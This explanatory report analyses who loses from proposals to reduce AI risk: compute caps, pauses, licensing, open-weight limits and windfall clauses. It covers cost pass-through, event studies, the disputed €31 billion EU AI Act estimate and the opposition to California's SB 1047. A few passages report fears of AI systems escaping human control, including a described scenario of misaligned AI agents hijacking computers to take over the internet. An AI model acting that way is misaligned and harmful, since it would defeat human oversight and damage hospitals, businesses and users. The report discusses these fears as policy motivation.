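# Who loses from proposals to reduce AI risk: the costs, the opposition and its effect

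## The five proposals and what counts as losing

Governments, researchers and some companies have proposed many ways to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Five recur in the policy debate: caps on computing power, pauses in development, licences for the most capable models, limits on releasing models for anyone to download, and windfall clauses, in which a developer promises to give away part of any enormous future profit. Supporters worry about dangers ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to the loss of human control over AI systems. Each proposal would also create losers, meaning people, firms or countries worse off under it than without it, though a proposal with losers can still be worth adopting. For example, a chipmaker might sell fewer chips, or a patient might wait longer for a drug that AI would have helped to find.

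### Training compute, weights and frontier developers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. *California SB 53* (2025, in the AGORA database), a law on advanced AI, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. To train a model, a developer runs it over large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs.

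Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. People also use "compute" loosely for the chips themselves, or for the chips together with their software and data-centre equipment (Vipra and Myers West, *Computational Power and AI*). Training compute has grown fast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

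Several of the proposals use training compute to decide whom a rule covers. Belfield explains that this is because officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas the developer can estimate in advance how many operations the training will take. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to plan for revising them.

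A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. SB 53 defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

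### What each proposal would require

A compute cap limits the number of operations (FLOP) in one training run, the computing power in one data centre, or the amount available to a country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a strict version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Two models already in use in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the 10²⁴ limit to train. The agreement would bind developers in every member country, with the United States and China in the lead. It would also bar hardware owners from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth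 about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before researchers know how to keep it from turning on or displacing humanity.

A pause halts or deliberately slows frontier development for a set time or until some condition is met. The draft by Scher and colleagues is both a pause and a cap, and its restrictions might stay in force for decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let authorities block training above a critical threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. He proposes a much milder measure, "pacing",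 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies could continue training but would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November 2026 Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Who loses from a pause therefore depends on whether it lasts two weeks at one company or decades worldwide.

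Licensing means that a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases certain models. Belfield describes both kinds of approval. Before training, a regulator would review the developer's case that the run is acceptably safe, much as regulators approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Before release, the regulator would look at independent test results and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. Licensing would apply only to the few companies capable of frontier training runs, provided that the threshold rises as runs grow. Its supporters mainly want to prevent the untested release of models that could help someone make biological or cyber weapons, or that could escape control. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but doesn't require it to get permission.

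Limits on open-weight models would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability or compute, or require safety tests first. A start-up or university laboratory can run open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B on its own machines without paying the developer for access. The legal duty would fall on whoever publishes the weights, but many of the people affected would be those who download them. The danger is that publication is irreversible. A user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month later cannot recall the copies. A company that serves a model from its own computers, by contrast, can cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model.

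A windfall clause applies to a developer's profits rather than its models. The developer makes a binding promise, before anyone knows which company will come out ahead, to give away a share of its profits above a very high threshold. If the threshold were $500 billion a year and the share one half, a developer with a profit of $600 billion would owe $50 billion, and one with a profit of $400 billion would owe nothing. The promise binds the company and, through it, the shareholders. Its purpose is to keep AI from concentrating wealth in a few firms while other people lose their livelihoods, and it does little against accidents or misuse.

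### The chain the costs travel along

Frontier AI depends on a long chain of suppliers, and a rule aimed at one of them affects the others by changing their orders. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make almost all advanced logic chips, and it dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the same package: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Nvidia, also American, designs the best-known AI chips and has TSMC make them. Many steps in the AI chain have only one to three manufacturers, which Belfield compares with nuclear technology, where each item under international export control has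 between 6 and 59.

Data-centre builders and cloud companies buy the chips. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. They rent computing power to developers that do not own enough of it. Developers sell access to their models, and thousands of other firms use those models to build products, from coding assistants to legal search tools. Academic researchers depend on the models both as tools and as objects of study. Businesses and individuals are at the end of the chain, using the models and the products built on them.

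Losses can spread both up and down the supply chain, because developers pay the suppliers above them and provide models to the start-ups and users below. If a cap forbids a large training run, the developer rents less computing power, the cloud company orders fewer chips, and TSMC has less reason to buy another machine from ASML. The lost spending could be large, since some companies had spent more than 80% of their capital on compute, according to a 2023 estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that Vipra and Myers West cite. If a licensing office holds up a release, start-ups and users lose out while they wait. Some proposals would also directly restrict companies at the top of the chain. Of the eight plans for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would cap chip production and restrict exports of chip-making equipment. One of these is the draft by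 Scher and colleagues.

Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, so its position under any given rule is harder to work out than ASML's. Host countries also have jobs, tax revenue and strategic position at stake. Taiwan and the Netherlands could lose a good deal from a cap even though neither has a frontier developer. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

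### Who obeys and who pays

Economists distinguish the party that hands over a tax from the party that ends up poorer because of it, and the same distinction applies to any costly rule. The legal burden is the duty the rule assigns to a party, while the final burden is the cost each party bears after prices, wages, investment and orders have adjusted.

Suppose a town charges its cinemas a tax of $1 on every ticket. Before the tax, they sold 1,000 tickets a week at $10. Afterwards they raise the price to $10.70 and sell 900. The cinemas bear the whole legal burden, because they send the dollar to the town hall. But each filmgoer now pays 70 cents more, and the cinemas keep 30 cents less per ticket ($9.70 after tax). The pass-through, the share of the cost that sellers shift to their customers, is 70%. It would be lower if the next town had a good cinema without the tax, since filmgoers would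 go there instead. In general, the side with fewer alternatives pays more of the tax, whichever side legally owes it.

An AI developer under a licensing rule is in the same position as the cinemas. Its compliance cost, the money it spends to obey the rule, might include testing and legal staff. If all its rivals face the same cost and customers have nowhere else to go, it can raise prices, and customers will pay most of the cost. If customers can switch to a cheap model outside the rule, the developer must absorb the cost, and its shareholders or employees lose instead. The companies named in a bill are therefore a poor guide to who loses from it.

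### Transfers, net losses and gains that never arrive

The $900 a week that the town collects from the cinema tax is a transfer, because filmgoers and cinemas lose it and the town gains it. The tax also causes a net loss, because 100 fewer tickets are sold each week. Some people who would gladly have paid $10 stay at home, the cinemas lose their custom, and the town collects no tax on the unsold tickets. If supply and demand are straight lines, this loss is half of $1 × 100, or $50 a week.

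Transfers cancel out when an analyst adds up the costs and benefits of a rule for society as a whole, but they are central to any account of who gains and who loses. The research organisation Equitable Growth (2023) made this point in a comment on US guidance for regulatory analysis, using the example of a federal rule that makes more workers eligible for overtime pay. Workers gain the extra wages and employers lose the same amount. A payment under a windfall clause is also a transfer, from shareholders to whoever receives the money. The sales that one developer loses to a rival when a pause binds only the first are mostly transfers too. By contrast, a finished data centre that stands idle under a compute cap is largely a net loss.

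Losses also differ in whether people lose something they already have or something they expected to gain. A construction firm whose data-centre contract falls through loses income this year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, users would keep their current AI applications but forgo better ones, so nearly all of their loss would be expected gains. Such losses are uncertain and easy to overlook, but they can be grave. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, cites that death as a reason he feels the urgency personally. Most future patients in his father's position do not know who they are and cannot lobby. Shareholders can lobby, and they feel a loss of expected profit at once because share prices already include the profits investors expect.

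### Worse off than what?

Every loss is measured against a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal, not how things stand now. Under the White House budget office's guidance, US agencies should allow for how the market would have evolved anyway. *Circular A-4* (Hay and Xie, 2023) compares the 2003 text of that guidance with its 2023 draft revision.

In a fast race this changes the answer a great deal, because a firm that would have lost the race anyway loses less from a pause and may even gain. Suppose there are two developers. The leader earns $4 billion a year from its current model, and a new one due in six months would raise that to $6 billion a year, so it expects $5 billion over the next year. The follower earns $1 billion a year but would lose all its customers when the leader's new model comes out, so it expects $0.5 billion. If a one-year pause forbids new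 releases, the leader earns $4 billion, which is $1 billion less than it would have without the pause. The follower keeps its customers and earns $1 billion, which is $0.5 billion more.

Voluntary commitments also change the baseline. Anthropic already plans to wait 14 days, so a law requiring everyone to wait 14 days would add nothing to its delay and would slow any rival that does not wait. A 60-day rule would delay Anthropic by a further 46 days. A country's loss depends on how long its lead would have lasted. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the United States would lose much more by pausing alone than by pausing with China.

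The baseline also includes any accidents and attacks the proposal would have prevented, which also harm particular people. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would hurt hospitals, small businesses and probably AI companies' shareholders, some of whom would also have lost from a pause. A full assessment of any of the five proposals would count both what the chipmaker and the waiting patient lose and the harm it would prevent, weighted by how likely that harm was.

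## How to trace a cost to the group that pays it and put a number on it

To find out what an AI rule costs a particular group, an analyst has to trace the cost from the wording of the rule to the people who end up poorer before estimating its size. Estimates tend to go wrong early, through mistakes about whom the rule covers or what firms would have done without it, and careful arithmetic later cannot correct those mistakes.

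### From the wording of a rule to the people who pay

The first step is to write the proposal as an exact rule, with a threshold, a scope, a starting date and a duration. "License frontier models" is too vague to cost. An invented rule such as "from 1 January 2028, for five years, nobody in the United States may begin a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence" is exact enough. If a bill leaves one of these points open, the analyst should cost each reading separately. Economists working for California began this way when they assessed new privacy regulations, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. One of the regulations makes businesses write risk assessments before they process certain personal data. The economists estimated its first-year cost at $89 million, $177 million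 or $354 million, depending on whether it covered a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses. But they then used the average, $207 million, which is not the cost under any of the three readings.

The next step is to list everyone the rule binds. The list should include companies that will cross the threshold later, because a limit fixed in FLOP applies to more developers as training runs grow.

The analyst traces the cost from each company on the list to its suppliers and customers. To do this, the analyst works out what the company would buy less of, and from whom, and what it would sell less of, charge more for or deliver later. The tracing stops at anyone who has a good alternative, such as a chipmaker that loses nothing because another customer takes the cancelled chips at the same price.

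The baseline needs fixing before any measurement starts, including whatever firms already do, which regulators call "business as usual".

The analyst then chooses a measure and finally removes double counting. Suppose a compute cap reduces a chipmaker's expected profits by $120 million a year indefinitely. If investors want a 10% annual return, they will value the company at $1.2 billion less, because $1.2 billion at 10% yields $120 million a year. This fall in share value already reflects the lost profits, so adding the two would count the same loss twice.

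Adding up lost sales can lead to the same mistake. Say a developer cancels $100 million of rented computing, so the cloud company buys $60 million fewer chips and the chip designer orders $20 million less from its manufacturer. The three suppliers have lost $180 million in sales between them, but that total counts some of the dollars three times. Each supplier's actual loss is the income it loses minus the costs it no longer has. Similarly, any cost that a developer passes on to its customers must be subtracted from the developer's own loss.

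### What each measure can show

Changes in share prices are the quickest way to estimate a cost. They reflect the effects investors expect in all the years they can foresee, and they can be measured even for a proposal that may never become law. But they measure only losses to the owners of listed companies, not to start-ups, laid-off technicians or patients.

Companies' own disclosures are firmer evidence, because a listed company that loses a large order because of a new rule generally has to tell its investors. But these disclosures appear only after the rule has begun to take effect, and they usually give lost sales rather than lost profits. A chipmaker that reports $500 million of lost sales, for example, is $300 million worse off if it never made the chips and so saved $200 million in production costs. If it made them and sold them elsewhere for $400 million, it is only $100 million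 worse off.

Official impact assessments multiply hours of work by a wage, add purchases, and multiply the total by the number of firms. Anyone can check these inputs, but most assessments stop at compliance cost. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* describes compliance cost as an important first step that leaves out pass-through to consumers and any disproportionate effect on small firms. Compliance cost also leaves out the losses of firms that abandon a regulated product. A start-up that does so spends nothing on compliance, so it appears in such an assessment as a saving.

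Only an economic model can estimate the cost of products that never appear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this the long-run opportunity cost of regulation and lists it alongside the short-run costs of administering the rules and losing output in the meantime. A modeller has to assume how many such products there would have been, and nobody will ever observe the true number. Even so, there may be no better way to measure the loss to a patient waiting for one of them.

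Surveys reach small and unlisted firms, which know their own costs better than officials do. But these firms also know what the survey is for, which gives them a reason to overstate those costs. Some people who offer figures are not affected by the proposal at all. Peko Wan, who runs Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told a trade publication that a proposed US reporting rule for advanced AI could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The government expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, and Pundi X was unlikely to be one of them.

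### Abnormal returns

A share can fall on the day of an announcement simply because every share fell. An event study separates the two, and economists have long used the method to measure what an event does to the value of a firm, as MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains. The usual formula, which Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, also teaches, is

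AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

R is the share's return (the percentage change in its price) over the event, and Rm is the whole market's return over the same period. b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If b is 1.4, the share tends to move 1.4% when the market moves 1%. a is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. Analysts estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to daily returns, typically over the year before the event. The part in brackets is the return they would have expected without the news, and AR, the abnormal return, is the difference between R and that expected return.

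Suppose an invented chipmaker is worth $40 billion, with a = 0.1% and b = 1.4. On the day a government publishes a draft compute cap, its share price falls 5% and the market falls 1.5%. The expected return is 0.1% + 1.4 × (−1.5%) = −2%, so the abnormal return is −5% − (−2%) = −3%, a loss of $1.2 billion. Shareholders lose $2 billion in total that day, but the other $0.8 billion is what they would be expected to lose given the market's fall.

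The $1.2 billion reflects a change in investors' expectations, not the full cost of the cap. If investors thought the cap was 20% likely in the morning and 50% likely by the evening, the $1.2 billion is 30% of its cost, and the full cost to shareholders would be $1.2 billion ÷ 0.3 = $4 billion. If they had already been certain of the cap, the price would not have moved and the cap would have appeared to cost nothing. This is a particular problem with laws, because news of them comes out gradually through leaks, drafts, amendments and votes. Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* lists the choice of event window among the complications of using event studies to assess regulation.

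Some evidence suggests that investors price AI policy in advance. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by kind of AI risk and tested whether a share's sensitivity to each kind of news helped to explain its returns. Only sensitivity to news in the misinformation category did so reliably. Shen attributes the peaks in that category mostly to news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and US executive orders. This link to policy is Shen's interpretation, so the finding is only suggestive.

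Comparing groups of firms helps to rule out other explanations. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured abnormal returns over three-day windows around news about AI agents. Around 24 February 2026, the sharpest falls were among the firms whose revenues the technology most directly threatened, as one would expect if the news were the cause. Trading volume was much less informative, because it roughly doubled both among vendors of IT services and in the control group. The researchers treat the exercise as exploratory.

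Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, found that the standard method of estimating abnormal returns works well over a few days when the timing of events is more or less random. It becomes unreliable in volatile markets, over long periods, and when events cluster in particular market conditions. Volatility matters because a larger market move magnifies any error in b. If the invented chipmaker's true b is 1.8 rather than 1.4, the estimate is off by 0.6 percentage points, or $240 million, on a day when the market falls 1.5%, and by 2.4 points, or $960 million, on a day when it falls 6%.

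Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reran a well-known study of the 2008 financial crisis, which had found that firms connected to the incoming Treasury Secretary gained when news of the appointment came out. The market had moved more than 6% on several of the days involved. The effect disappeared when they compared the connected firms with a portfolio of other shares chosen to match their earlier movements (synthetic control). They also regard one firm's abnormal return on one occasion as a case study, and prefer averages over many firms. News about AI policy often arrives when markets are volatile and concerns only a handful of companies, which is close to the worst case for estimating its effect from share prices.

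### One fixed cost, two developers

Compliance costs often have a large fixed part, which is a heavier burden for small firms. Suppose a licence requires $2 million of tests, legal work and paperwork, whatever the size of the model. That is 1% of the cost of a $200 million training run and 20% of the cost of a $10 million one.

Pass-through can widen the gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that each developer's sales equal the cost of its training run, and that customers regard the two products as close substitutes. If its customers stay, the large developer can raise prices by 1%, collect an extra $2 million and lose nothing. The small developer would need to raise prices by 20% to do the same, but its customers would leave, so it can only match the 1% rise. That brings in $100,000 and leaves it $1.9 million worse off. The legal burden was $2 million for each developer, but the final burden is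 nothing for the large developer, $1.9 million for the small one and $2.1 million for customers.

This result depends on which developers the rule covers. If competition from a foreign rival outside the rule keeps prices from rising, neither developer can pass on its costs, and each bears its full $2 million. If the rule exempts training runs that cost less than $100 million, the small developer pays nothing while its larger rival has to comply. The small developer can still charge the higher price, so it gains $100,000.

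Estimates for the EU AI Act follow a similar pattern. They come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out in late 2020. For a firm with no quality management system (documented internal procedures that outsiders can audit), the estimated first-year cost of bringing one AI product to market is €264,400 to €401,450 with 100 employees and about €216,000 to €319,000 with 50. The smaller firm pays roughly 60% more per employee. The evidence is thin because the figures start from one expert's experience with medical devices at Philips, and the researchers assumed that half of the set-up cost was fixed.

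When they divided the Act's total cost among industries, they also assumed the pass-through, with developers, the businesses deploying AI and end users all ending up with equal shares.

### The 31-billion-euro dispute

The most widely repeated cost figure in AI policy is based on the same study. In July 2021, Mueller claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the draft Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

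The Commission's researchers had begun with a typical AI system worth €170,000. They estimated that meeting the draft's five main requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, would take about 343 hours a year at €32 an hour. With outside services and extra staff, the annual cost came to €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. They then divided forecast AI spending in the EU by €170,000 to get a number of systems, and multiplied. What they got depended on which systems they counted and on how much they thought firms were already doing:

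| Systems covered | Firms' starting point | EU cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | No requirement met yet | €31.3 billion |
| All AI | Some requirements already met | €24.2 billion |
| High-risk AI only (10% of systems) | Some requirements already met | €2.4 billion |
| High-risk AI only, including outside certification | Some requirements already met | €4.4 billion |

All four sums use the higher of two forecasts of AI spending. With the lower forecast, the €2.4 billion falls to €1.0 billion.

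Mueller's figure matches the top row. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (September 2021) replied that this figure "grossly exaggerates" the cost, because the main requirements apply only to high-risk uses, which CEPS's researchers had assumed to be 10% of systems, and because most firms already follow some of the required practices. The first objection matters far more, since it cuts the total by 90%, while the second cuts it by less than a quarter.

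CEPS conceded that others could reasonably challenge the 10%, and Mueller told Tech Monitor that it was arbitrary, that up to 35% of the European economy lay in sectors the draft called high-risk, and that regulators could lengthen the list. CEPS had already answered that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, not all school software. Even if Mueller were right and 35% of systems were high-risk, the study's method would give €8.5 billion, or €11 billion if no firm already met any requirement, which is about a third of his headline figure.

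He had a better point about existing practice, arguing that if companies already do what the law asks, there is less need for the law. A Commission spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill. Both can be right if the accounting is consistent. When a firm would have done the work anyway, neither the cost of that work nor the safety it brings is due to the rule.

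Mueller also wrote that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The study's figure of that size is the upper estimate for a firm of 100 people with no quality management system. For the 50-person firm he had in mind, the upper estimate was €319,000.

The other side's numbers had faults that made the cost look too low. Most experts at the study team's own workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and the team did not estimate the cost of delay while a company waits for certification. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gave a still lower estimate, a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or at most 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, plus another 2–5% for verification. The study team's figure for 2025, after allowing for existing practice, was 11% before certification.

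One reason is that the Commission left out some categories of cost, as Haataja and Bryson noted in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*. It omitted the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI systems already had one, and its staff said that including them would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A maker of medical scanners may already have such a system, but a new software firm is less likely to. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, saw a precedent in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, for which the Commission had calculated the savings from one set of rules but not the cost of complying with them.

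Neither side's estimate described what happened in 2021–25, because the duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. When the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in 2025, it warned that missing technical standards and delays in appointing authorities could raise compliance costs significantly. No one had estimated the cost of these problems in 2021.

After the dispute, the €31 billion figure appeared in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article also cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association. That matches the 2020 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, with 10% of systems covered. The study's figure for the EU alone was €0.7 billion.

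### Language models as compliance officers

Because official estimates are so shaky, the AEI article used estimates from three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, in March 2025. Each was asked to act as a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours needed to comply with two California privacy regulations and a federal proposal. The proposal would make developers of advanced AI report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter.

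| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | within 400–580 | within 400–580 |
| California: automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

The author concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs, but the table only weakly supports that. ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure for the federal rule and mostly below it for automated decisions, and Claude's estimate for the federal rule was four times ChatGPT's. All the chatbots' estimates of the California regulations' costs in later years were higher than the state's. But none of the estimates came from observing a company do the work, and asking a chatbot to play a compliance officer may well produce a long list of tasks. A stronger model's estimates would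 have the same problem unless someone checked them against hours that real firms had logged.

The official figure of 333 hours per company depends heavily on the assumed number of companies. The Bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected between zero and 15 of them, and the author divided by 15. With five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's.

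A more basic fault is that the article's dollar totals are about ten times too high. It puts the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion, discounted at 2% a year. But the official figures it quotes are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which at that rate come to between $0.46 billion and $0.71 billion over ten years. The totals based on Claude's and Grok's hours, $47 billion to $74 billion, are too high by the same factor.

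Official estimates can also be either too low or too high. The article cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, of 200 federal paperwork estimates. The auditors found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Why firms overstate costs and sponsors understate them

A company has a reason to overestimate what a new rule will cost it, because a high estimate may persuade lawmakers to weaken the rule. It risks little by exaggerating, since outsiders can't see its books and the figure is a forecast. Companies can also overestimate honestly, because managers price a rule using the staff and methods they have today, before anyone has written templates or found a cheaper way to comply. Three trade groups told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its estimate of 5,000 hours was much too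 low. They may have been right, but they would have had reason to say so even if the estimate was accurate.

The sponsors of a rule want it to pass, and they too can shape the cost estimate. They can assume a narrow scope, low wages and well-prepared firms, and leave out whatever is hard to count, such as a delayed launch or a start-up that never tries to enter the market. They can do all this without saying anything false. In the European case, both sides could cite a real study for most of their figures.

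A company's estimate can be checked against what it tells investors. It would like the loss to look small to them, but the law punishes it for misleading them. If it warns a legislature of ruin and tells its shareholders that the effect will be immaterial, the second statement deserves more weight. A sponsor's estimate can be tested by asking whether the sponsor would put money behind it. Mueller suggested that if the Commission truly believed companies would not have to pay for quality management systems, it should offer to reimburse any that did. The Commission's spokesperson pointed instead to its existing programme of support for new firms.

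## How to tell whether opposition changed a proposal

People who expect to lose from an AI rule often fight it, and the rule may then fail or come out weaker. That doesn't prove their opposition caused the result. A governor might have vetoed the bill anyway, or a sponsor might have cut a clause to please an ally. As with measuring a loss, the analyst needs a baseline, in this case what would have happened if nobody had fought the proposal. Nobody can observe that baseline, but several kinds of evidence help to estimate it.

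### The tests

The first step is to establish the order of events, because an objection can only have caused a change that came after it. The analyst lists who opposed the proposal, when each group objected and what it stood to lose. Private lobbying is harder to trace than public statements, so a group that sends a letter late may already have been lobbying by phone for months.

The analyst then compares successive versions of the text. If the clauses that opponents attacked are removed while the clauses they ignored remain, the opposition probably changed the proposal. This may not be apparent from the final vote, since a bill can pass after being greatly weakened.

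Few politicians admit to giving way to a lobby, so their stated reasons are useful mainly when their later actions can confirm or contradict those reasons. A governor who rejects a bill, citing one of its features, and then signs another bill with the same feature probably had other reasons for the rejection too.

Comparing a bill with a similar one that faced less opposition is the closest thing to an experiment. But the second bill usually faces less opposition because it requires less of companies. If it passes, the analyst can't easily tell whether that is because of its milder requirements or the weaker opposition.

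The last step is to look for other explanations, such as the decision-maker's earlier views, a change in federal policy or one party's election gains. If one of these would have produced the same outcome by itself, the opponents deserve little credit.

### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups fight harder than others. When a group defeats a law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. One member of a small group with large stakes may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign, but no member of a large group with small stakes gains that much.

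Suppose a rule would cost five developers $100 million each and benefit 20 million residents by $50 each. The residents would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having on balance. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign against the rule would cut its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That cut is worth $20 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing. A $10 million counter-campaign that raised the chance by 20 points would be worth only $10 to each resident. A resident who gave $10 would supply a millionth of the money and could expect to gain a thousandth of a cent from it.

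Olson thought large groups organise mainly when members get something for themselves by joining. For example, a union wins its members better pay and can then lobby as a sideline. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, existed long before it wrote in support of the California bill discussed below.

Olson's argument fails in several ways when applied to AI. Some people campaign out of conviction, even against their employers' wishes. A few rich donors can pay for a cause on behalf of millions who would never donate. Small groups can also split, as AI developers have, with Anthropic funding supporters of stricter rules and OpenAI's president funding their opponents. Voting takes so little effort that a large group can act without much organisation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot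 measures in November 2026. Even when the argument correctly predicts who will organise, a well-organised group can still lose.

### SB 1047 in the legislature

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good case for trying the tests because both sides argued in public for months. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. GPT-4's training run used a fifth of that number of operations, so the bill would not have covered it.

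Developers of such models would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The state Senate approved the bill 32–1 on 21 May.

Much of the organised opposition became visible after that vote. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* describes the letters that legislators received over the summer. Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation in California, and Google wrote that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI announced its opposition on 21 August. These companies were the most likely to bear the legal burden.

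Investors and start-ups had a less direct stake in the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against it. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, and more than 130 founders sent a letter warning that vague language could "kill California tech". Few of the founders were likely to spend $100 million on a training run, but many built products on models that larger companies released for free.

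The academic opponents included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters. Some of these people also had commercial interests. Stoica, for instance, co-founded the AI company Databricks.

Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, they called methods for reducing AI risks immature and said the bill neglected proven harms such as deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill separately.

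Wiener amended the bill several times, most heavily on 15 August, and the main changes answered objections that critics had already made:

- He removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, and left a smaller oversight board.
- He removed the penalty of perjury for developers who lied to the state about their tests. Y Combinator's letter had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim that grew out of this clause.
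- He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law.
- He narrowed the shutdown requirement after open-source developers complained.

Wiener himself thanked critics in the open-source and AI communities for comments that had led to amendments, so critics probably did change the text. But the letter from the members of Congress can't have shaped the August amendments, because it is dated the same day.

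The concessions won over one important critic, Amodei, who wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. OpenAI still announced its opposition six days after the amendments. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30–9 the next day.

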